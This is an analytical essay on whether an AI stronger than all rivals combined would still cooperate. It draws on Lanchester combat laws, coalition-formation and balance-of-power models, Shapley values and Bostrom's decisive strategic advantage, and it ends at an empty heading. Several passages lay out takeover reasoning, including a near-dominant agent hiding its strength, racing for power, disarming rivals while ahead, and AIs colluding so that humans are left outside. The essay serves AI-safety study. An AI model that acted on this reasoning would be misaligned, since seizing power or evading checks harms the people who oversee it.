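# Would an AI more powerful than all others combined still find cooperation worthwhile?

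## Three degrees of superior power, and what cooperation means here

Political philosophers, game theorists and scholars of international relations have long studied cooperation between parties of unequal strength, and researchers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently taken it up too. Much of this work concerns the strongest party. A state, an army or an AI system that could defeat any one of its rivals may still lose to several of them fighting together, which gives it a reason to leave them alone or bargain with them. It loses that reason if it becomes strong enough to defeat all of them at once. Whether it would still have other reasons is disputed, and the answer affects what people could expect from a very powerful AI.

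*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the website Cold Takes, argues that AI systems with no more than human skills could become numerous enough to beat "the combined forces of the entire world", and that people should not then plan on a compromise, because by default the AIs' own goals would decide how the world runs. *The polarity problem* describes a more hopeful situation, in which several superintelligent AIs exist and people keep some influence as members of a coalition, much as small states do. With only one such AI, people's safety would depend on how close its goals were to theirs.

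These two pictures differ in how strong the strongest party is. An agent is anything that pursues goals and can act on them, such as a person, a state or an AI. Its power is its ability to prevail in a conflict, which for most purposes can be represented by a single number. A coalition is a group of agents that act together and pool their power. A leading agent is stronger than any single rival but weaker than all its rivals combined. A dominant agent is stronger than all its rivals combined, meaning it holds more than half of all power. Some leading agents could destroy all their rivals one at a time, while others would exhaust themselves first. The three degrees of superiority are therefore enough power to beat any one rival, enough to beat all of them in turn, and enough to beat all of them united.

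In *Leviathan*, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic reason for thinking that no human being is dominant. People differ in strength, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others", so no one can claim what others cannot. The argument rests on a fact about human bodies and would fail for any agent that outmatched every possible confederacy. Hobbes later sets two conditions for a group to protect its members. It must be large enough compared with the enemy it fears, and it must act under a common direction, because people who each follow their own judgement cannot protect one another.

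### Three rivals of power 3, 4 and 5

Suppose three rivals have power 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 12. To work out how a fourth, stronger agent would fare against them, we need a rule for how much power the winner of a fight loses. The best-known rule is Lanchester's square law, named after the English engineer Frederick Lanchester. He and M. Osipov developed it during the First World War to model battles between forces using aimed fire (Slavík and Švígler, 2026, *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*).

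Let A and B be the sizes of the two forces at a given moment, with equally effective units on both sides. Each force loses units at a rate proportional to the size of the other, so in suitable units of time A falls at the rate B and B falls at the rate A. Then A² and B² both fall at the rate 2AB, so the difference A² − B² stays constant during the battle. When the weaker force is gone, the square of the stronger force's remaining size equals the difference at the start. A force of size a that beats a force of size b therefore keeps √(a² − b²) units. For example, a force of 5 that fights a force of 3 ends the battle with 4, where simple subtraction would leave it with 2.

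An agent of power 6 beats the strongest rival, which has power 5, and is left with power √(36 − 25) = √11, or about 3.3. It then loses to the rival of power 4, because 11 is less than 16. Fighting the rivals in a different order wouldn't help, because the squares of their powers add up to 9 + 16 + 25 = 50, more than the agent's 36.

An agent of power 10 has a fighting strength of 10² = 100. If it fights its rivals one at a time, it has 75 left after beating the rival of power 5, 59 after the rival of power 4 and 50 after the rival of power 3, so it ends with power √50, or about 7.1. If the three unite, their strength is 12² = 144, so the agent loses and the coalition is left with power √44, or about 6.6.

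An agent of power 13 beats even the united three, since 169 − 144 = 25, and keeps 5.

| Agent's power | Share of all power | Against the rival of power 5 alone | Against all three in turn | Against all three united |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33% | wins, keeps 3.3 | loses | loses |
| 10 | 45% | wins, keeps 8.7 | wins, keeps 7.1 | loses |
| 13 | 52% | wins, keeps 12 | wins, keeps 10.9 | wins, keeps 5 |

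The agents of power 6 and 10 are both leading agents, but their rivals threaten them to very different degrees. Any two rivals can beat the agent of power 6 by uniting, because even the weakest pair has a combined power of 7. Rivals who never coordinate can also beat it by exhausting it one after another. The agent of power 10 is in danger only if all three rivals unite before the fighting starts. If the rivals of power 4 and 5 join forces and the rival of power 3 stands aside, the agent's strength, measured as power squared, falls from 100 to 19 after it fights the pair and to 10 after it fights the bystander. It therefore needs to keep only one rival out of the coalition. Models of coalition formation address how it might do that and whether the coalition would hold.

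An agent needs more power to beat its rivals united than one by one, and the gap widens with the number of rivals. Against a hundred rivals of power 1 each, it needs power above 10 to beat them one by one and above 100 to beat them united. An agent of power 11, with about a tenth of the total power, could defeat all of them if they didn't unite.

### What the square law takes for granted

These results depend on the square law, which requires that every unit on each side can fire at the enemy throughout and that each side's losses depend only on the number of enemies shooting. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) describes the alternative for unaimed fire, such as the bombardment of an area, where a side's losses also increase with the number of its own units in the area. Fighting strength then grows in proportion to numbers instead of their square, and for otherwise equal forces the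 winner keeps a − b. Under this linear law, an agent gains nothing by fighting its rivals separately. The agent of power 10 would have 5 left after fighting the rival of power 5, then 1 after the rival of power 4, and would lose to the rival of power 3.

Data from real battles do not settle which law to use. MacKay finds the fit to the 1943 tank battle of Kursk not very good, and notes that researchers who fitted a more flexible version to battle data got an enormous variety of best values. One analysis of a range of battles that MacKay cites implies replacing the square with a power of 0.7. An agent would then need power of about 19 to beat the three rivals one by one, which is harder than beating them together. So the range of power in which an agent can beat its rivals one by one but not all together may be wide, narrow or empty. With equally effective units, the larger force wins whatever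 the exponent, so the limits of 5 and 12 stay the same, and the line between a leading and a dominant agent does not depend on the square law.

It does depend on treating power as one number. When units differ in quality, the square law measures a force by its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. In an example MacKay loosely bases on Kursk, red has twice as many units as green, and each green unit is three times as effective. Red wins, because 2² is more than 3. But if green splits red into two equal halves and fights them in sequence, green wins and keeps nearly 60 percent of its force. Multiplying a force's numbers by the square root of its effectiveness gives a single figure for its power, but the figures for unlike allies do not add up exactly. Four ordinary units have power 4, and one unit nine times as effective has power 3. By MacKay's formula for mixed forces, the five together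 have power of about 8.1 rather than 7, so adding up the members' power can understate the power of a mixed coalition.

MacKay points out that when a small force with far better weapons faces a very large one, the small force finds targets everywhere, while the large force cannot make full use of its numbers. The early stages of the battle may then follow a law closer to the linear one, and the small force may do well even where the square law predicts its defeat. An AI with a few extremely capable weapons would be in roughly the small force's position.

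The example also leaves out time. It assumes that the agent cannot rest, recruit or plunder between fights. An agent of power 6 that could rebuild fully after each victory would defeat all three rivals, and one that added their resources to its own would do so sooner. But delay could equally help the rivals by giving them time to arm or to find one another.

### Caplow's groups of three

In 1956 the American sociologist Theodore Caplow published a classification of three-member groups that also depends on how one member's strength compares with that of the other two combined. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) restates its assumptions. Members may differ in strength, and a stronger member seeks to control a weaker one. Each would rather control two others than one, and one rather than none. A coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. If a stronger member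 tries to force a weaker one into a coalition that does the weaker one no good, the attempt provokes a coalition against it.

Caplow listed six patterns of strength in groups of three and added two more in 1959. A, B and C are the members in descending order of strength. If A is weaker than B and C together, Caplow expects A or B to form a coalition with C. If A is stronger than B and C together, Caplow expects no coalition, because B and C would still lose if they joined and A "has no motive to form a coalition". The 1959 additions cover cases where A is exactly as strong as B and C together. B and C can then block A but cannot control the group, so Caplow expects A to form a coalition with one of them.

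Shenoy turned this into a measure of each member's control, defined as the number of others it controls as a share of all control relations in the group. When A is weaker than B and C combined, their union reduces A's share to zero. When A is stronger than both together, its share is 100 percent whether or not they unite. The measure doesn't account for the order of fights, so it cannot distinguish an A who could defeat B and C one after the other from an A who could not.

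### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Writers on AI usually describe the upper end of the scale with two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other areas large enough to allow complete world domination. His paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory.

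Later papers define a decisive advantage more narrowly. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires an effective countermeasure against every possible move by opponents. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale requires that the actor be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology, and that it be politically plausible that it would. Pimpale's closest historical parallel is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several senior officers argued for a preventive war, and President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people it would kill. For the question of cooperation, it is better to separate ability from will, as Bostrom does, because the dispute is over whether a dominant agent would choose to fight.

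*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage among states. At the lower level, a state could gain sweeping superiority, for example with an AI-built cyberweapon that wrecks a rival's infrastructure, while the rival's nuclear deterrent stays intact. At the higher level, a state would have a "strategic monopoly" on power, and its rivals would be subject to its will. A state at the lower level might win every exchange short of nuclear war and still have good reason to be cautious. A single figure for its power would not reflect this.

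A singleton can arise without conquest or a dominant agent. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and the worldwide spread of a self-enforcing moral code. A singleton may contain many independent agents with their own goals, and its inhabitants may choose its policies. A dominant agent that set up a singleton could rule alone or give others votes in it.

### Four kinds of cooperation

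Cooperation here means that a very strong agent leaves others with something it could try to take. In trade, the weaker party keeps its goods and labour and exchanges some of them. In restraint, the stronger party does not attack, with or without a promise. A negotiated split divides land, resources or income by agreement instead of by fighting. Shared control gives the weaker party a say in decisions, for example through a vote or a veto.

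A reason for one of these forms of cooperation may not be a reason for another. Suppose the agent of power 13 has a neighbour of power 3 that can grow food with fewer resources than the agent would need. The agent then has a reason to buy the food, but no reason yet to give the neighbour a vote. Suppose instead that it faces all three rivals united. It would lose 8 of its 13 units of power in defeating them, so it might well prefer a negotiated split, even if it didn't want to trade with anyone. If it suspects that it has underestimated its rivals' combined power by 2, and that they have 14, it has a reason for restraint until it has a better estimate.

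The weaker party's position also differs from case to case. If a neighbour survives because its food is cheap, it depends on the agent still needing that food, and a better machine could end the arrangement. A neighbour with a veto still has a say after it stops being useful, as long as the agent cannot take the veto back.

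## The case that coalitions make the strongest agent cooperate

The oldest form of the argument comes from the study of relations between states. If a very strong state conquers some of its neighbours, the rest can expect to be next, so they all have a reason to defend one another even if they agree on nothing else. In *A Study of War* (1942), the American political scientist Quincy Wright described the balance of power as a system that keeps every state convinced that aggression would meet an invincible combination of the others. As long as the strongest state believes this, it leaves the others alone and they never have to fight it.

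This argument assumes only that the strongest party prefers not to lose, not that it is kind, keeps its word or shares anyone's goals. That makes the argument attractive to people who doubt that anyone can give a powerful AI good goals.

*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann 2024), a Foresight Institute book that Duettmann first wrote with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson, applies the same reasoning to AI. Its chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, takes the United States Constitution as a model. The founders cared more about avoiding tyranny than about finding the ideal ruler, so they gave each official the least power the job required and set institutions against one another. The chapter proposes treating AIs the same way. An AI that is one small player among many can get a lot done by trading with the others, so it has an interest in keeping up the rules that make trade possible. If it breaks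 the rules, the others resist it together. A drive to survive or to gather resources then does little harm, since the AI can satisfy it only by dealing with others on terms they accept.

A coalition has to be able to resist the strongest agent physically as well as legally. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, an earlier chapter, describes automated defences under many owners, each watching the rest. If one part goes rogue, the others must be able to gather enough force to counter it.

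AIs might also be better than states at forming such alliances. *Welcome New Players* suggests that AIs with open source code could check how a partner would act before relying on it, and that software could find partners and settle terms far faster than people. Programs that can read one another's code might, without a sovereign, supply the common direction that Hobbes thought a group needed.

The chapter also describes a limit. If a single entity grows until it is almost as big as the rest of the world, the shared expectation that everyone deals by consent can break down, even before any agent becomes dominant.

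In *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post replying to the book, Bayesian Investor doubts that the arrangement would do much for people even if it worked among AIs. Constitutional checks depend on politicians' limited ability to collude, and AIs may collude far more easily. The post compares people's position to that of cats, which have succeeded in getting humans to feed them and pay for their medical care. But humans also coordinate to spay cats, and cats can't take part in that decision. The post concludes that checks and balances between AIs would "at best leave humans in a precarious position".

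### When a coalition holds

A coalition strong enough to beat the leading agent might not stay together, because its members could turn on one another once they had won. Both the hopeful and the doubtful accounts assume that it would. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008) studied this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, with ruling groups such as a politburo or a circle of generals in mind, where no court or constitution can hold anyone to a deal.

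Each agent in their model has a fixed amount of power, and a group's power is the sum of its members'. Within any group, a subgroup wins if it holds more than a given share of the group's power (one half in the examples below). A winning subgroup can permanently expel the rest of the group without any loss to itself. Those who remain at the end divide a fixed prize in proportion to their power, so an agent of power p in a final coalition of total power P receives a share p/P. Those expelled get nothing. Every agent therefore wants to be in the final coalition and wants P to be as small as possible.

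Because no promise is binding, an agent that promises never to turn on its partners will still throw them out if it later holds more than half the group's power and would gain by doing so. The partners foresee this and refuse to help it gain that much power.

A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup with more than half its power is willing to throw out the rest. Members of such a subgroup will hesitate if some of them would be thrown out next. The test therefore starts with the smallest groups. An agent on its own is self-enforcing, since it has nobody to throw out. A larger group is self-enforcing if none of the subgroups with more than half its power is itself self-enforcing. Otherwise, the least powerful of those self-enforcing subgroups takes over. Acemoglu and colleagues derive this result from a set of axioms, and again from a game in which members propose smaller coalitions and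 vote on them. There is only one possible outcome unless two groups have exactly equal power.

Suppose three rival agents, called 3, 4 and 5 after their power, form a coalition. Any two of them could throw out the third. But if 3 and 4 got rid of 5, 4 would then get rid of 3, so 3 won't take part. Agent 5 would likewise get rid of either partner. Since the weaker member of every pair would refuse to join, the group of three holds. A coalition lasts because the subgroups that could overthrow it would fall apart themselves.

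By the same reasoning, when agents have nearly equal power, groups of one, three, seven and fifteen are stable, and groups of other sizes up to fifteen are not. Any group of four, five or six contains three members who together have a majority and can trust one another. A majority of a group of seven takes at least four members, and no group of four, five or six is stable, so the group of seven is.

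### The 10 shut out, the 10 let in

If an agent of power 10 joins the agents of power 3, 4 and 5, total power is 22, so a coalition needs more than 11. The three weaker agents have 12 between them, and they can trust one another. They throw out the strongest agent, which gets nothing although it is at least twice as strong as each of them.

To survive, the 10 needs only one of the three on its side, which would bring that side to at least 13. But whichever agent accepts the offer ends up alone with the 10. Two partners would be no safer, because even the 4 and the 5 together have only 9. The 10 therefore can't make an offer that its partners could believe.

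With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the strongest agent fares much better. The three weaker agents again have enough power to throw it out, 13 against 10. But the 2 and the 4 refuse to join, because once the 10 is gone, the 7 is stronger than both of them together and would throw them out. A coalition of the 10 and one partner never holds, and neither does a coalition of the 10 and two partners it outweighs. The only group of three left is the 4, 7 and 10, where the 10's partners have a combined power of 11. These three throw out the 2 and rule, and the 10 receives 10/21 of the prize, or about 48 percent.

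The 10 has the same power in both cases. Whether its rivals throw it out depends on whether they can trust one another, and small changes in power can reverse the outcome. If the 2 grew to 3.5, the 7 would no longer outweigh its two weaker partners, who would have 7.5 between them. The three could then throw out the 10 safely.

The last example has five agents, with powers 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. The four weaker agents hold 22 of the total 42, enough to defeat the 20, but the 3, 4 and 5 would then throw out the 10, as in the first example. The 10 expects this and won't help. No one will help the 20 against the others either, because if the four lost even their weakest member, the remaining three would have at most 19, and the 20 would throw them all out and rule alone. So all five survive, and the 20 shares the prize with the other four, though it would rather not.

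Here the coalition check works as its supporters hope, and a very strong agent shares power because it cannot break up the opposition. But the arrangement is precarious, because losing any one of the four to accident or illness would give the strong agent everything.

### Shedding power or racing for more

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the strongest agent will often be left out unless it is weak enough to be a safe partner or strong enough not to need one. Their rule applies to an agent of any power that faces the agents with powers 3, 4 and 5 from the earlier example.

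| Agent's power | Who ends up ruling | The agent's share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | the 3, the 4 and the agent | 39% |
| 6 | the 3, 4 and 5 | 0% |
| 10 | the 3, 4 and 5 | 0% |
| 13 | the agent alone | 100% |

An agent with power between 5 and 12 gets nothing. If its power is below 5, the 3 and the 4 give up less by partnering with it than with the 5, so they leave out the 5 instead. If its power is above 12, it needs no partner.

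The strongest agent's exclusion is less robust at the low end of this range than at the high end. An agent of power 6 could form a lasting coalition with the agents of power 3 and 4. They leave it out only because they would get a smaller share of the prize than if they joined with the agent of power 5, so a different way of dividing the prize might let it in. An agent of power between 9 and 12 is stronger than any two of its rivals combined, so no pair could safely accept it on any terms.

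In this model, a leading agent can thus either give up enough power to become an acceptable partner or gain enough to rule alone. The agent with 6 units of power would have to give up just over 1 unit to become acceptable, but would have to more than double its power to rule alone. The agent with 10 units would have to give up more than half its power to become acceptable, but would need to gain just over 2 units to rule alone. The closer a leading agent is to dominance, the more sense it makes to race for the remaining power it needs.

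Its rivals can work this out too. In *Defend Against Physical Threats*, the Foresight Institute warns that those who fear a global takeover may attack first. *Welcome New Players* adds that this danger exists even if a takeover is impossible, as long as people believe it could happen. The 3, 4 and 5 have a strong reason to attack while the 10 is still at 10. The 10, in turn, has reason to hide its strength, grow faster or attack one of them before they unite. In this case, the threat of a coalition gives both sides a reason to attack rather than cooperate.

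The threat of a coalition gives the strongest agent a reason to cooperate only if the coalition would leave a cooperative agent alone. In the example of agents with power 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker agents throw out the strongest however restrained it has been, because they gain from its absence and it cannot commit itself to staying harmless.

In a follow-up, *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009), the same three economists studied juntas, small groups that rule jointly, usually after a coup. They let the members' power change and found that a member may gain by reducing its own power. The table shows why. In a group whose members have power 3, 4, 5 and 6, the strongest would get nothing, but by cutting its power to 4.5 it would get 39 percent of the prize. The member with power 5 would then be removed instead, which gives it the same reason to reduce its own power.

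Giving up power helps only if the other agents can see that it has happened and that it will last. A general can send away a regiment and recall it in a week. An AI that deleted most of its copies could presumably make more, unless it had also handed over the computers needed to run them. It would be better to give up weapons that take years to rebuild, since the other agents would have time to react.

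### What binding promises would change

Everything so far depends on the agents being unable to make binding promises. If the 10 could make one, it would go from being excluded to having the strongest position. It could win with any one of its three rivals, while they could win without it only if all three joined together. If the four agents joined a coalition one at a time in random order, the 10's arrival would give the group a majority whenever it came second or third, which is half the time. Each of the others would be decisive one time in six.

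*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), which models groups that merge step by step through binding agreements, argues that software agents may be able to bind themselves where states cannot. No outside body can keep a sovereign state in a treaty it wants to leave. Software agents can place collateral in escrow, post bonds that they forfeit if they quit, or have a shared protocol carry out the agreement. The paper's results are stronger when an agreement can end only by everyone's consent, because any arrangement that includes all parties then lasts, however it came about.

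Such devices are limited when power is very unequal. A bond deters betrayal only if it is worth more than what the betrayer would gain, and the 10 could not post a bond worth more than ruling alone. The devices also fail if the 10 can seize the escrow or rewrite the protocol after it wins. They look more useful for keeping together a coalition of weaker agents, none of which could overpower the enforcer, than for making a nearly dominant agent safe.

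The paper also warns that a coalition of all the negotiating agents may be efficient for its members and still be a cartel to everyone else, which bears on people's place in such a world.

### States that can hand over resources

Agents can also reach a settlement without trust if one immediately gives another some of its power. Acemoglu and colleagues do not allow such transfers, but Niou and Ordeshook (1986) do in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*. In their model, each state's strength in war is measured by how much of a resource it holds. Leaders want more of the resource, but they put their country's survival first and think ahead to the situations that an alliance or a war would lead to. Niou and Ordeshook distinguish a system in which no state's existence is threatened from one in which no state is at risk of losing resources.

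A state is essential if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition, which is a coalition that holds more than half of all resources and would lose its majority if any one member left. A state survives if and only if it is essential.

In the earlier example of states with 3, 4, 5 and 10 units, the strongest state forms a minimal winning coalition with each of the others, and the three weaker states form one without it. Every state belongs to at least one such coalition, so all four survive. A transfer can bring this about. If the states with 10 and 5 units threaten the state with 4, it can give 1 unit to the strongest, which then has 11, exactly half the total. The other three also have 11 between them, so they cannot defeat the strongest state, and it cannot defeat them as long as they stand together. They will, because losing any one of them would tip the balance in its favour.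 The strongest state accepts the transfer because trying to get more than half would unite the others against it.

| Powers | Who survives in Acemoglu and colleagues' model | Who survives in Niou and Ordeshook's model |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | all |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | all |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | all | all |
| 1, 5, 7, 9 | 5, 7, 9 | 5, 7, 9 |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 | 13 |

The first two rows of the table support the balance of power. When a threatened party can secure its safety by transferring resources, neither the strongest nor the weakest has to be eliminated. The strongest state can still extort resources, but only until it holds half of the total.

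In the fourth row nobody is dominant, but the 1 still disappears in both models. Any two of the 5, 7 and 9 have a majority, so no coalition needs the 1 to reach a majority. This resembles Bayesian Investor's fear that powerful AIs might check one another without needing human help. The result depends on who is willing to defend the 1. If a state is safe whenever some coalition could stop its attackers, even one that doesn't need it as a member, the 1 survives too. For that to happen, the other states would have to care about preserving the current distribution, not only about their own place in a majority.

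The 1986 model assumes that alliance agreements hold. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, dropped that assumption and modelled states with no outside power to enforce anything. They concluded that a balance of power keeps every state sovereign in at least one possible world, which they compared to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. This refutes the claim that a balance must fail without an enforcer, but it doesn't show how often real rivals are in such a world. The historical record of weaker states uniting is mixed.

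### War costs, growth and trade

In the basic versions of these models, the winners lose nothing by fighting. In the example with agents of power 3, 4, 5 and 10, each of the three weaker agents would get 1.8 times as much by throwing out the 10 as by sharing with it, if shares are proportional to power. If the fight destroyed more than 10/22 of the prize, or about 45 percent, all three would do better to let the 10 stay. Under Lanchester's square law, the three would keep only 6.6 of their original combined power of 12, so losses on that scale are plausible.

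Losses can also undo a coalition that was stable when the war began. Suppose the 5 hangs back while the 3 and the 4 do most of the fighting, and it ends with 3.5 of the coalition's remaining 6.6. It is now stronger than its two allies combined and can throw them out. Each member therefore has a reason to let the others fight first, and knows that the others have the same reason.

Uneven growth can end the balance. If the 10 grows by 10 percent a year while its rivals stand still, it reaches 12.1 after two years and is dominant. The settlement in which one state holds exactly half is more fragile, because any growth by that state that the others don't match will end it. Uneven growth can also break the coalition from within, since the 3, 4 and 5 hold together only until the 5 passes 7, the combined strength of the other two. In *The Balance of Power* (1989), Ordeshook, Niou and Rose extended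 the theory to cover growth, preventive war, the costs of war and geography. They found a basic conflict between the role of a balancer, which shifts its weight to whichever side needs it, and that of a central power.

The models also assume that the prize stays the same size when an agent is removed, so the survivors always gain from having fewer partners. Real partners produce things, so removing one can shrink the prize. If the 10's presence made the prize more than 83 percent larger, the 3, 4 and 5 would each get more by keeping it than by removing it. They would then have a reason to spare the 10 other than fear of one another.

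## The case that coalitions stop mattering once one agent outweighs all others together

Every version of the coalition check needs a group of rivals that could win together. Among agents of power 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker ones have a combined power of 12, so the outcome depends on whether they can trust one another. If the strongest agent has power 13 instead, trust makes no difference, because the other three would lose even if they cooperated perfectly. Learning to cooperate could save the weaker agents in the first case, but in the second they can only hope to grow or that the strongest agent shrinks.

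*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* uses this reasoning against the view that a balance of power among many AIs would protect people. If the AIs' goals differ from people's and the AIs are willing to coordinate, the comparison that matters is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans. In that case, the dominant agent is itself a coalition, and the people outside it have no one left to ally with.

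### Counting who is needed

Game theorists model such situations as weighted majority games. Each player has a weight, here its power, and a coalition wins if its members together hold more than half of the total weight. A winning coalition can take a prize worth 1, and a losing coalition gets 0.

The Shapley value measures how much each player matters in such a game. Suppose the players join a group one at a time, and each earns credit for whatever its arrival adds. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining. In a majority game, a player earns a credit of 1 if its arrival turns a losing group into a winning one, and 0 otherwise, so its value is the fraction of orders in which its arrival makes the group win.

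With only three players, whose power is 3, 4 and 5, any two make a majority, so whoever joins second completes it. Each player joins second in two of the six orders, so each has a value of 1/3 despite their unequal power.

A fourth player with any power between 6 and 12 would win with any one partner and lose only if the other three united. The player with power 10 in the earlier example was in the same position. Four players can join a coalition in 24 different orders.

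| Place in which the strong player joins | Orders | Who tips the balance |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | whoever joins second |
| Second | 6 | the strong player |
| Third | 6 | the strong player |
| Fourth | 6 | whoever joins third |

The strong player tips the balance in 12 of the 24 orders, so its value is 1/2. The players with power 3, 4 and 5 each tip it in 4 orders, so each has a value of 1/6. These values are the same whether the strong player has power 7 or 11, because the same coalitions win in both cases.

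A second tool, the core, is the set of stable splits of the prize, meaning those that no group of players can improve on by breaking away. For a strong player between 6 and 12, the core is empty. The strong player and the 3 could take the whole prize, so a stable split would have to give those two everything and leave the 4 and the 5 with nothing. The strong player and the 4 could also take the whole prize, so the 3 would have to get nothing as well. The strong player would then hold all of it, and the 3, 4 and 5 would gain by uniting against it. Whatever the players agree on, some winning group has a reason to overturn it, so all of them, including the strong player, have to keep bargaining.

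Once the fourth player's power exceeds 12, it wins alone and can defeat any group that leaves it out. In all 24 orders in which the players can join, the group starts winning only when the fourth player arrives, so that player's value is 1 and the other three have a value of 0. The core now contains only one split, which gives the fourth player the whole prize. No group can improve on that split, because no group without the fourth player can take anything.

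The jump from 1/2 to 1 is this large because the strong player has only three rivals. Against a hundred rivals of power 1 each, a player whose power is a whole number w, up to 101, turns a losing coalition into a winning one in w of the 101 positions in which it might join, so its Shapley value is w/101 and rises steadily to 1. At power 50 it holds a third of all power and already has a value of about one half, even though its rivals could still win without it. The core still changes abruptly, since it is empty until the player has at least as much power as all hundred rivals together.

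These calculations measure only what each player can add to a winning force. A neighbour that grows food, or that could do great damage while losing, has a value of 0, the same as one that can do neither.

### When the stronger side only probably wins

A majority game treats a margin of one unit as certain victory. Real fights are less predictable, and economists often model them with a formula usually credited to Gordon Tullock. If one side has power a and the other has power b, the first side wins with probability

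p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

The exponent m measures how reliably greater power brings victory. At m = 0 each side is equally likely to win, and as m grows the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 100%. At m = 2 the odds of winning equal the ratio of the squares of the two sides' power, and Lanchester's square law compares the same squares to determine who wins a battle.

The table gives the agent's chance of beating the 3, 4 and 5 united, who have 12 between them.

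| Agent's power | Chance of winning with m = 1 | Chance of winning with m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 41% |
| 13 | 52% | 54% |
| 24 | 67% | 80% |
| 120 | 91% | 99% |
| 1,200 | 99% | 99.99% |

Passing the halfway mark no longer changes much. An agent of power 13 is dominant by definition, but it would still lose to its united rivals almost half the time. If each coalition is worth its chance of beating everyone outside it, the strong player's Shapley value also rises gradually instead of jumping from 1/2 to 1. With m = 1, each player's value is its share of all power, so going from 10 to 13 raises the strong player's value from 45 to 52 percent. With m = 2, it rises from 55 to 66 percent.

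People often ask about an AI that is vastly more powerful than everyone else combined, and the size of that lead matters. An agent with slightly more than half of all power has nearly as much to fear from a coalition as one with slightly less. At ten to one, it has a 9 percent chance of losing if the exponent m is 1 and a 1 percent chance if m is 2. To reduce the risk to one in a thousand, it needs a lead of about a thousand to one with m = 1, or about 32 to one with m = 2. Nobody knows which exponent would fit a conflict between an advanced AI and the rest of the world, so nobody can say how large a lead would be enough.

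A small risk also adds up if rivals can try again. An agent that faces a 1 percent risk in each of a hundred separate challenges has about a 37 percent chance of surviving them all. This gives it a reason to avoid provoking its rivals, and a stronger reason to disarm them while it is ahead, so that they cannot try again. Even a small remaining risk from coalitions can therefore push a dominant agent away from cooperation.

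### Why human holders of such an advantage might hold back

An agent that could win a fight might still choose not to start one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a singleton. He compares this to the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, though he calls the analogy only a vague one. The United States could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible, then threatened to destroy any other country's nuclear industry, and carried out the threat if necessary. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated a strategy of this kind.

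The United States could also have traded its nuclear monopoly for a strong international government, and in 1946 it proposed a version of this, the Baruch Plan. A United Nations agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted, so their share of control would have been too small to protect them.

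Bostrom lists several things that might stop a human organisation from using a decisive advantage, and argues that each might not stop an AI. One is that people value additional resources less as they get more. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion. An AI could have goals for which the last unit of resources is worth as much as the first.

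Suppose that in peace each agent holds resources in proportion to its power, and that the winner of a fight takes everything without loss. Under the contest formula with m = 2, an agent of power 13 facing a coalition with combined power 12 would hold 52 percent of all resources in peace and have a 54 percent chance of winning everything in a fight. If every unit is worth the same to the agent, it does slightly better by fighting. If the worth of resources grows only with their square root, the peaceful share is worth 0.72 of the full prize and the gamble 0.54, so the agent keeps the peace. At power 120 against the same coalition, the agent holds 91 percent in peace and wins 99 percent of the time, so it gains by fighting under either assumption. Diminishing returns therefore make an agent cautious when the outcome is uncertain, but give its neighbours little protection when it is almost sure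 to win.

People also follow rules other than maximising a result, such as refusing to do certain things whatever the benefit, stopping once they have enough, or acting as their role seems to require. Revolutions often disappoint the people who start them, which makes others wary of irreversible, unprecedented steps. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI might follow no such rules, and might foresee consequences clearly enough to have less reason for caution.

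Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty people out of a hundred seize power, thirty-five of them could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the rest. Similarly, in the ruling-coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues, sixty equally powerful conspirators would shrink to thirty-one. Each of the original hundred therefore has a reason to uphold the existing order. A single unified AI lacks this reason because it has no partners to fear.

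The remaining obstacle is the human, moral and economic harm of conquest, which Bostrom thinks would have been almost unthinkably large in a nuclear war for world control, even during the US nuclear monopoly. Better technology could reduce that harm. He imagines a country that could disarm all others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or one that could persuade most of the world's population to disarm willingly.

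At each step he argues only that an AI *need not* share the human trait, which leaves open that one could. An AI whose makers had given it a firm rule against seizing power would hold back however weak its rivals were. But that restraint would depend on its makers getting its goals right, which the coalition check does not require.

In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post on the same chapter, Katja Grace (2014) questions the idea of a single unified agent. Copies of one AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity but not act as one party, because different companies and governments might control them. In a guest section of the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects that even in wartime, coalitions would share technology until at most a handful of factions remained. If he is right, coalitions have their effect before any one agent outweighs all the others.

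### Was the American monopoly decisive?

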